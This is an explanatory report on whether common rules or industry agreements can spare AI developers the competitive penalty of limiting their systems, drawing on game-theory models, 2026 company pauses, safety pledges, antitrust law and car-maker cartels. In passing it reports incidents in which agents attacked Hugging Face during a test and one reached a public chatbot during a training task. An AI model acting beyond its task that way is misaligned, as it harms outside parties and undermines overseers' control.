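# Can a common rule stop AI companies from losing out when they limit their systems' power?

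## Why a company that limits its AI's power can lose out, and what a common rule changes

Companies that develop artificial intelligence can limit what their systems may do and how powerful those systems may become. For example, a developer might give an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own) a fixed budget, or require it to get a person's approval before it acts. Such limits can make a product slower or less useful, so a company that adopts them alone may lose customers and fall behind competitors that do not. One proposed remedy is a rule that sets the same limits for every developer. Whether it works depends on what the rule limits, who checks compliance, which competitors stay outside it and who benefits from it. Shipowners, carmakers, chemical firms and banks all faced these questions before AI companies did.

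In this report, power restriction means a limit on what an AI system may acquire or control, on how far it acts without human approval, or on how capable it may become. A company restricts resources if it caps the computing power its agent may rent in a day. It requires human approval if it lets the agent prepare payments but has a clerk release each one. A developer can also bar its models from designing or training their successors. This prevents recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same. A frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached, can set a ceiling on capability, for instance by ending a training run once the model passes a set test of breaking into computer networks. Such a ceiling limits what customers pay for, whereas a daily cap on computing power might cost a company almost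 nothing.

Each of these limits can cost a developer money in two ways. The clerk's salary and the hours of delay are an absolute cost, which the developer bears even when every rival employs a clerk too. The competitive penalty is what a developer loses to rivals because it accepts a restriction that they do not, in this case the customers who leave for an agent that pays at once. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a speed cap on self-driving cars as an example of how safety can reduce performance. Such a cap can also cost a company money in both ways. A taxi company that caps only its own fleet loses passengers to faster fleets. If the cap covers every fleet, those passengers come back, but everyone still arrives later and some people take the train instead.

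A uniform mandate is a requirement that binds all competing developers at the same time, whatever its legal form. Four instruments could create one. Regulation orders or forbids conduct in advance and punishes breaches. Liability makes a developer pay after its system causes harm. In procurement, a government buys only from suppliers that accept the limits. In an industry agreement, competitors promise one another the same restraint. At best, these instruments remove the competitive penalty, but the absolute cost remains, and its size matters a good deal.

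### The hockey players

The standard illustration comes from ice hockey. Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, began with a 1969 Newsweek report. Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins had just suffered a brain injury from an opponent's stick, yet players still would not wear helmets. Bobby Hull, a Chicago star, gave vanity as the simplest reason. Many players believed that a helmet would make them less effective and put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He said that if the league made them all wear helmets, nobody would mind.

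A column in the Taipei Times (2005) goes further and says that players who vote in secret ballots almost always favour a helmet rule, but this is only a columnist's summary. The passage in Schelling is based on what a few players told a magazine, so it works as an illustration but supports little more.

The players complain of both problems. If a helmet dulls a player a little, it will still do so under a league rule, but he will no longer be at a disadvantage against bareheaded opponents, because there won't be any. Schelling noticed that a rule can also change how people see restraint. They may think a player who volunteers to wear a helmet is a coward, but nobody thinks a baseball batter is timid for wearing the helmet his league requires.

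He then extended the case to any number of people and asked for the size, k, of the smallest group that could gain from restraint while everyone else carried on as before. If k equals the whole population, an agreement is worth signing only if everybody signs. If k is smaller, a partial agreement can leave its members better off than no agreement, though the people who stay out do even better. He uses whaling as an example of a partial agreement failing. When enough vessels hunt without limit, restrained whalers can't gain from their restraint, however many of them there are, and the more they hold back, the more whales an outsider catches.

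### Two developers and a fine

An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Two developers share a market worth 100. They split it equally if both restrict their systems or if neither does. If only one restricts, it keeps 30 and its rival takes 70. Restricting costs a developer 5. Each unrestricted developer also causes both firms an expected loss of 15, for example through accidents that scare customers away from the whole industry. If both restrict, each earns 50 − 5 = 45. If neither does, each earns 50 − 30 = 20. If only one restricts, it earns 30 − 5 − 15 = 10, and the other earns 70 − 15 = 55.

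| First developer's payoff, then the second's | Second restricts | Second does not |
|---|---|---|
| First restricts | 45, 45 | 10, 55 |
| First does not | 55, 10 | 20, 20 |

A developer earns more by going unrestricted whatever its rival does. It earns 55 instead of 45 if the rival restricts its system, and 20 instead of 10 if the rival doesn't. So both go unrestricted and earn 20 each, though each would earn 45 if both restricted their systems. In either case, a developer gains 10 by dropping the limit, from 20 in extra revenue and 5 in saved costs, less 15 in damage to itself. The extra revenue causes the problem. If customers didn't switch developers, each developer would spend 5 to avoid losing 15, and would restrict its system whatever the other did.

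If a regulator fines any developer it catches without the limit, the expected fine must be at least 10 to cancel the gain. The expected fine is pF, where p is the probability of detection and F is the fine. If inspectors catch one breach in five, F must be 50, which is everything a developer takes in when the two split the market evenly. At exactly 50 the developer is indifferent, and any higher fine makes keeping the limit the better choice. Doubling the detection rate to 0.4 halves the necessary fine to 25. Weak inspection therefore requires very large fines, but a fine larger than a company can pay deters it no more than the largest fine it can pay.

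If the absolute cost rises from 5 to 30, two restricted developers earn 50 − 30 = 20 each, the same as they earn with no rule. They gain nothing from the mandate, and at any cost above 30 it leaves them worse off. Enforcement also gets harder, because dropping the limit now gains a developer 35, so with p at 0.2 the fine must reach 175.

Outsiders may still want the rule, because the table leaves out harm to people who neither own these companies nor buy from them. Suppose the restriction costs 40, and each unrestricted developer causes the public an expected 40 in damage. The mandate then costs the two companies a combined 20 and spares the public 80. That could be excellent policy, but the companies will not ask for it, and nobody can truthfully tell them it costs them nothing.

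A third developer that the rule does not cover makes the outcome worse for the other two, even when the absolute cost is low. It sells what they may not sell, so customers move to it and the competitive penalty returns, this time because the two obey the law. It also continues to cause losses that fall on all three. The other two may still be better off than with no rule if the third stays small. But if it can grow to serve most of the market, they bear the cost of limiting their systems, lose customers and still face much of the danger.

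A mandate's coverage gap is the set of competitors it misses because of where they are, how large they are or how they release their models. Companies can create such a gap by moving. Askell and colleagues point out that private AI firms can generally relocate easily, so a national rule may lead governments to compete for them. If each government then weakens its standards for fear of losing business to a laxer one, the result is a race to the bottom, a term also used for companies that undercut one another on safety.

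The table treats the two developers as identical, which real ones never are. A large company may easily afford the lawyers and testers that a rule makes it hire, while the same expense puts a start-up out of business. Economists call it "raising rivals' costs" when a company supports a rule because the rule burdens its competitors more. A company's support for a rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule is harmless, or that it restricts anything the company wanted to do.

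### What the formal models add

In the table, each developer moves once and cannot respond to the other. Economists and game theorists have built more detailed models. All of these show what follows from assumptions about how developers compete, and none measures how real companies behave.

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, used a general form of the same table to ask when companies will hold back together. They found five conditions that help: each company expects the others to hold back, joint restraint is worth a lot, a company that holds back alone loses little, a company that drops its limit alone gains little, and everybody does badly if nobody holds back. In the example above, the first condition, trust, makes no difference. A developer certain that its rival will keep the limit earns 45 by keeping it too and 55 by dropping it. If it is certain that the rival will drop the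 limit, it earns 10 by keeping it and 20 by dropping it, so it drops the limit either way. But if dropping the limit alone earned only 40, a developer would earn more on average by keeping it whenever it put the chance of its rival doing the same above two-thirds. Talk, inspection visits and published commitments would then start to matter, because they could raise that estimate.

Fines and lawsuits make it less profitable to break a common rule. Askell and colleagues think this is the most likely reason why drug companies, which also profit from being early, do not compete by cutting safety, since the law and the market already make them pay for failures. They also compare two industry schemes. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. This may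 be because the nuclear scheme is backed by a government regulator that can impose sanctions. Their analysis assumes that moving first brings at least a moderate advantage. They concede that this may be wrong for AI, since late entrants often do better in other markets.

Can companies manage without the regulator if they can watch each other and react? The question became topical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier AI and the heads of several rival firms voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study it with a model of two profit-seeking firms that continuously adjust their speed of development between zero and a maximum of one. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, below that maximum. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms face a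 risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at the smaller rate β.

The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh express the danger as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would give a race the same value it has in their model. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and there is no equilibrium in which both keep pace with safety for good. If it is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace together is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between these two thresholds, either can happen. These results cover strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions, though they get a similar pattern when firms can also react to the past.

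Fudenberg and Koh's two thresholds separate absolute costs from competitive penalties, though they don't use those terms. When both firms slow down to the speed of safety, each gives up (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth, which is the absolute cost. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α. The difference, (1 − g)β, is the competitive penalty, which is zero if a rival's progress does not hurt the firm.

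In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical cases in the middle band, a leading firm earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down alone until its rival catches up. That loss of about 1.5 per cent is enough to deter it from slowing down alone. Under their formula, two level firms that slow down together each earn 0.40. A common rule would therefore help companies in this band, and it would need fairly little enforcement, because once both have slowed down and expect it to last, neither wants to speed up. Below the band, the firms prefer to race. A mandate there would need permanent enforcement and would have to be justified by harm to other people, which Fudenberg and Koh leave out of the firms' calculations.

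Secrecy weakens self-restraint because the longer a company can develop a model before its rival sees it, the longer the lead it can gain by breaking that restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of risk, joint restraint survives only if this delay is short enough. This is a reason to inspect what companies have built as well as what they sell.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest combined score for skill and speed wins, and a disaster is more likely if the winner kept less safety. Suppose skill varies over as wide a range as the safety choices, and each team regards a rival's success as just as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's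 skill, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. If every team knows everyone's skill, the chances rise to 67 and 83 per cent, because a leader that sees a close runner-up cuts its precautions to stay in front.

Armstrong's result conflicts with Fudenberg and Koh's because their models differ in timing. Armstrong's teams choose once, so knowing about rivals' progress can only frighten the leader. Fudenberg and Koh's firms move repeatedly, so they can punish what they see rivals do, and the prospect of punishment holds them back. Regulators who want AI companies to disclose their progress are counting on the industry to resemble the repeated game.

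The number of teams also matters. More teams usually mean more danger, but when each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters much more than corner-cutting, extra teams lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. In the simplest case, hostility matters more than either factor. If two ignorant teams mind losing only half as much, the 50 per cent risk falls to zero. In the simplest case, too, teams gain nothing by giving up safety. They all cut precautions equally, so each has the same chance of winning as it would with full precautions, and no team would lose its place under a rule that restored them.

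A mandate can also do harm, at least in theory. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers repeatedly choose safe or unsafe work and tend to copy whoever earns more. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds penalties and rewards. For short races with a large prize, the results fall into three regions, depending on the risk of disaster. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, the formulas put the boundaries at risks of about 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, developers move towards safe work without being pushed. Between the two figures, they would all be better off working safely but move towards unsafe work, so sanctions are useful only in this region. Below 33 per cent, unsafe work leaves developers better off as a group, and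 penalties merely hold back useful work.

In the 2020 model, a careful developer sanctions a careless competitor by slowing it down, which also slows the careful developer somewhat. If the sanction is strong enough to stop the careless developer entirely, and the prize is large, it can secure safe conduct throughout the middle region. However, applying it everywhere over-regulates the low-risk region. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) describes a way to avoid this by letting developers voluntarily pledge safe conduct and punishing only those who break a pledge. Safe behaviour then spreads in the middle region without the over-regulation.

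The 33 per cent figure is a poor guide to policy because the 2020 model counts only the developers' own welfare, and a disaster in it wipes out only the gains of the developer that took the risk. If the model also counted harm to bystanders, some of the over-regulation would look prudent. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this literature, argues more broadly that existing models largely assume winner-takes-all races, and that AI development need not be one if institutions and markets favour cooperation.

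Han's group has since tested such a race with people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised their own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more careful than those facing 60 per cent, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

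In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players were clearly more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead made players more careful in one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048) but had no significant effect in the other (p = 0.113). The players were also in a short game with no customers to lose, so whether AI companies behave the same way has to be judged from the companies' own record.

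## AI companies' voluntary limits and the antitrust obstacle

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their own development in 2026, and both have described the disadvantages. OpenAI acted first, after a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to release. OpenAI had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. New security rules had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its monitoring systems used about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity they monitored. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering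 projects to work on security (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

The monitoring is a burden whatever rivals do, while the two lost weeks are a competitive disadvantage only if rivals used them to get ahead. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had just said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. By early September, Anthropic had also temporarily changed its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

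Later in September OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. Brockman and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI cites the pause as a choice it had to make without knowing whether other developers kept comparable standards.

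The September pause is a poor measure of what voluntary restraint costs, because OpenAI had other reasons to stop. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. Repeated incidents of this kind may force a company to stop whatever its rivals do. Lost sales would also be hard to attribute to the pause, because OpenAI was already turning customers away. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had closed its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to new subscribers because heavy use of its Astra model was straining its computing capacity.

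Anthropic's delay is better evidence because the company says no incident forced it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend). Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

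Anthropic also adopted a rule that, for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. The rule slows recursive self-improvement slightly and still allows safety and security research.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that outsiders cannot check either measure. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company decides what counts as safety research. But the post also concedes that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something.

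It is less clear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay. Anthropic had also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model for four months. Amodei thinks this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That would be a competitive penalty, but he can estimate it only by guessing what Anthropic and its rivals would otherwise have done.

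All these accounts come from the companies, and both companies want a law that would slow their rivals too, so they have a reason to stress the disadvantage of limiting their own systems. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta likewise wrote in a July petition that no developer could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". However, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reports that OpenAI helped shape the petition's language, so the petition is less independent than it looks.

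### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' written policies are better evidence that they fear losing out if they limit their systems, because the policies account for that risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its internal policy for models with dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI announced a new version in April 2025, it said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Rundown AI cited this clause in 2026 as a weakness in OpenAI's calls for restraint.

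OpenAI's conditions require it to first confirm that the rival has really done this, judge that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that once a dangerous system is on the market, OpenAI's restraint prevents little additional harm.

The last condition keeps OpenAI's safeguards above the rival's, but OpenAI can still lower them as the rival lowers its own. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, with 10 the strictest, and OpenAI's are at 8. If a rival releases a comparable system at 3, the clause allows OpenAI to drop to 4. If the rival then drops to 1, OpenAI can drop to 2. The laxer developer's safeguards therefore determine how far OpenAI can lower its own. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

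Such a clause gives a rival little reason to keep its safeguards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back partly because they expect a rival to retaliate if they don't. But a developer that has already dropped its safeguards would hardly mind if OpenAI became slightly less careful, especially as OpenAI has promised to stay stricter than that developer.

Anthropic has weakened its voluntary commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, tied more capable models to stronger safeguards, and the company said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. A version from October 2024 already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no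 longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy therefore calls for a pause mainly when Anthropic is far enough ahead to lose little by pausing.

Four months later Anthropic set out what a wider slowdown would need. According to an analysis from Fudan University, well-resourced frontier developers in different countries would have to act under the same conditions, which the analysis takes to mean that both the United States and China must take part. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That criticism of the pledge is fair, but Anthropic's delay in November did not depend on anyone else, so the company will accept some penalty even though it has stopped promising to.

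### What the joint pledges require

Companies have also made promises together. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

| | Seoul commitments | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, with the US president |
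| Duties | Publish a safety framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and stop if risk cannot be kept below them | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee |
| Checks | Public reporting; each company explains what part outsiders play, if any | The external auditor, and an overseer whom Trump promised to name |
| Sanctions | None | None; the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable |
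| Limit on power | Conditional, at a threshold that each company sets | None among these duties |

The Seoul text contains the stronger promise. A signatory undertakes "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below its thresholds. This limits capability, and the limit would be severe for a company that reached its threshold. But each company chooses its own threshold, so a careless developer can set a high one and still honour the commitments in full. Because the promise binds all signatories at the same time but sets no common limit, it leaves the competitive penalty for restraint roughly unchanged.

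Not all of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments published the frameworks requested by February 2025. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks that year. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in 2026, no body could rule on whether its new policy still met the commitments.

The White House Accord covers how companies supervise themselves. An external auditor may find out whether a developer follows its own rules, which is useful. But if those rules allowed it, a company could satisfy the auditor and still give its agents unlimited money, copies and computing power. Two months later, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, still reported no new laws and "no real enforcement".

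Auditing might matter more if auditors had greater access. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like that of employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with them and that the White House Accord advocates similar steps. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on the Substack site thezvi, thinks the companies have not fully kept the commitment. He says they let evaluators in but withhold full access to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, the fear of losing out to competitors weakens inspections as well as voluntary limits.

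### Can good practice spread without a rule?

Amodei believes that companies can also raise each other's standards without any agreement, in what he calls a "Race to the Top", the reverse of the race to the bottom. He writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks each of these recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided their choice. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that rivals can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them.

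The mechanism is plausible because a few hundred researchers can work almost anywhere they like. If a safety practice attracts people a company needs, the company can gain by adopting it alone. In the two-developer example, a developer's revenue fell from 50 to 30 when it alone restricted its system. If its restraint also attracted engineers worth 25, it would come out 5 ahead.

The order of events is some evidence for Amodei's account, though a common cause, such as pressure from governments, would explain it too. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its own framework in May 2024. OpenAI also matched the commitment to embedded evaluators within days.

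Mowshowitz likes the recruitment effect but suspects it may mislead. Candidates who want to work at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may say a safety practice drew them there, whether or not it did. The rival then overestimates how much recruits care about the practice. He grants that this usually does good, but a company that discovered the error would have less reason to keep the practice.

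Amodei concedes that his strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic's example therefore draws rivals into two races at once, one to higher standards and one to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks the standards at Anthropic's "top" are still too woefully inadequate to justify speeding up the race to superintelligence. Amodei has also conceded that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully.

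The practices that have spread in this way are frameworks, reports and access for evaluators. They involve some expense and embarrassment for a company, but customers hardly notice them. Keeping the pledge to pause would have meant Anthropic losing its position, and on that pledge the company moved towards its rivals' terms. Recruits would have to value a capability limit very highly to make up for the customers it drives away, and Amodei gives no evidence that they do. He himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he and OpenAI both now call for shared limits on capability or on the pace of development.

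### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

If no AI company wants to slow down alone, competitors could agree to slow down together, but in the United States that could break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts condemn some agreements between competitors without considering whether they had any benefits. These include price fixing and plain agreements to restrict output, since restricting output raises prices.

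Suppose two developers each plan to release a stronger model in March, then agree to wait until September. Customers have to use the older models for another six months. Neither developer needs to hurry or cut prices to keep up, and neither loses customers to the other, which is what a cartel would want. The companies may sincerely want time for safety work, but the effect on buyers is the same whatever the motive, and a court can't easily tell what the motive was.

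The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price for contracts, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to consider that argument because antitrust law assumes that competition is good for buyers and leaves exceptions to Congress. Companies that lose such a case can owe customers three times the damage, and executives can go to prison for the worst offences.

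Antitrust law allows much else. Any developer may slow down by itself, as Anthropic did in November. Competitors may write technical standards together, and courts then weigh the benefits against the harm. The federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 that companies may generally share information about cyber threats. Competitors may also lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt other competitors, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to government since 1961. If Congress ordered every developer to wait 60 days, developers would not need an agreement, and obeying the order would not be a conspiracy. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to the industry agreement but barely restricts the other three instruments.

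### The request for a waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He wrote that some of the most helpful coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

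Senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Some politicians therefore thought existing law too strict before Amodei made the case publicly in his essay.

The first reaction from the Trump administration was hostile. It came the week after the essay from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law together with the Justice Department. Ferguson did not name Anthropic and said he was giving a personal opinion. He said all his alarm bells go off when companies ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at once. In his view, the regulations would protect established companies from challengers, and the exemption would let those same companies coordinate.

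Ferguson describes a familiar way of raising rivals' costs, and a cartel combined with a costly licensing rule is more dangerous than either alone. A cartel usually collapses when newcomers arrive to sell what its members hold back, but it lasts if the licensing rule keeps them out. However, his point is about what the companies stand to gain and has no bearing on whether their systems are dangerous, since a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs.

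Smaller developers made the same complaint. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" could not write the rules for such an important technology. Cohere competes with those companies, so he too has an interest in the outcome. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and regulators also feared the waiver would strengthen the largest firms.

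OpenAI doubted that anyone needed an antitrust exemption. Chris Lehane, its chief lobbyist, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and that they needed no exemption to talk about it. Antitrust experts told reporters that existing doctrines already allow companies to coordinate on preventing a catastrophe. Altman agreed that developers should not wait, and The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him as saying that OpenAI did not need an exemption or a law "to begin the work". He listed measures each company could take by itself, such as a written safety case before a major training run.

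The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of agreement. Developers can probably compare tests, report incidents and discuss how to monitor agents without a waiver. Agreeing on when to start a training run or how fast to improve their models would be much riskier, but only that kind of agreement would remove the competitive disadvantage. Amodei's phrase "safety conversations" seems to mean the less risky kind. But in October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. As the headline shows, the administration was no more sympathetic than Ferguson had been.

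At the start of December 2026 the companies still had no antitrust exemption in law. VandeHei and Allen found that Congress had passed nothing in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported that negotiators were about to release the final text of the defence bill and had agreed to include three measures on chip exports to China. She did not report whether the bill would include the antitrust exemption. Amodei had meanwhile turned to calling for a legal mandate, and VandeHei and Allen quote his reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

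He is right that a waiver would do less than its critics fear and its supporters hope. It would permit an agreement but couldn't make anyone sign. In Schelling's terms, the group that signs must be large enough to gain even if the other companies don't limit their systems. If Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers stayed out, the signatories would face the same competitive disadvantage that a company now faces when it limits its systems alone. A waiver helps most in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where two firms would each willingly keep pace with safety if they expected the other to. In that range, it might be enough for the firms to be able to talk legally and check each other's training runs.

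### How car makers agreed not to compete on clean engines

Companies allowed to coordinate on safety might not use that permission to become safer. Car makers have agreed on limits to speed and engine power, but in two other cases they coordinated on pollution control, and the authorities concluded that they had used the cooperation to do less to control pollution.

The American case began in 1955, when Los Angeles had severe smog and the car makers agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without charging each other royalties. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued their trade association and the four largest manufacturers, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that since 1953 they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing and installing these controls.

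According to the complaint, the companies had agreed to install new equipment only on a common date, then tried to push that date back. One device sent fumes escaping from an engine's crankcase back into its cylinders. The companies could have fitted it nationwide on 1962 models, and some were willing to, but they agreed to wait until 1963. In 1964 they agreed to tell California that they could not install exhaust controls before the 1967 models. California then approved devices made by independent suppliers, which would have allowed the state to require controls sooner, and the car makers proved able to install them on 1966 models.

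The companies denied wrongdoing and settled in October 1969 without paying a fine, so no court ever tested these allegations. The consent decree, a settlement that a judge can enforce, barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about those controls. It also required them to license the pooled patents to anyone without royalties.

The patent pool could have slowed the development of exhaust devices even if nobody had meant it to. A company that spent heavily on a better device would have had to give it to its rivals for free, so it could gain nothing by being first. Customers also paid little extra for clean exhaust. The main thing that might have pushed a company to improve its device was the fear that a rival would show regulators what was possible, and a common installation date removed that fear.

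The European case is better documented because the companies admitted their part. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler also took part but avoided a fine of about €727 million by reporting the cartel. Between 2009 and 2014, engineers from these companies, including Volkswagen's Audi and Porsche brands, met regularly to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a solution called AdBlue. More AdBlue removes more nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe, but the car then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

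In these meetings the companies agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and they shared their estimates of how much AdBlue a car would use. Each company then knew that the others would not use the technology to clean exhaust much better than the law required. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel only for restricting technical development, with no accusation of price fixing. The decision was separate from the scandal over Volkswagen's use of software to cheat in emissions tests.

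While the cartel operated, European law held every car maker to the same minimum emission standards. Any company could exceed them, but the cartel turned the minimum into a maximum as well. A hypothetical example shows why this is attractive. Suppose an agreement requires every AI developer to use at least 10 per cent of its computing power to monitor its agents. One developer considers using 20 per cent, to win over banks that worry about rogue agents. Its rival would then have to match it or lose the banks. If the two assure each other that they will stop at 10 per cent, each avoids using another 10 per cent of its computing power on monitoring. The banks have no better option, and both developers can truthfully say that they comply with the safety standard.

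Developers that told each other in advance which precautions they planned would have much less reason to exceed them. This would particularly damage AI safety if Amodei is right about the Race to the Top, in which companies compete for recruits and customers by being more careful than their rivals.

The car cases do not show that every joint limit works this way. The car makers held back a precaution, the cleaning of exhaust, whereas Amodei wants developers to hold back the dangerous product and use the time for precautions. The Commission also told the car makers that they could lawfully standardise the filler neck of the AdBlue tank, agree quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop the software that doses it, but could not agree on how well their cars would clean exhaust.

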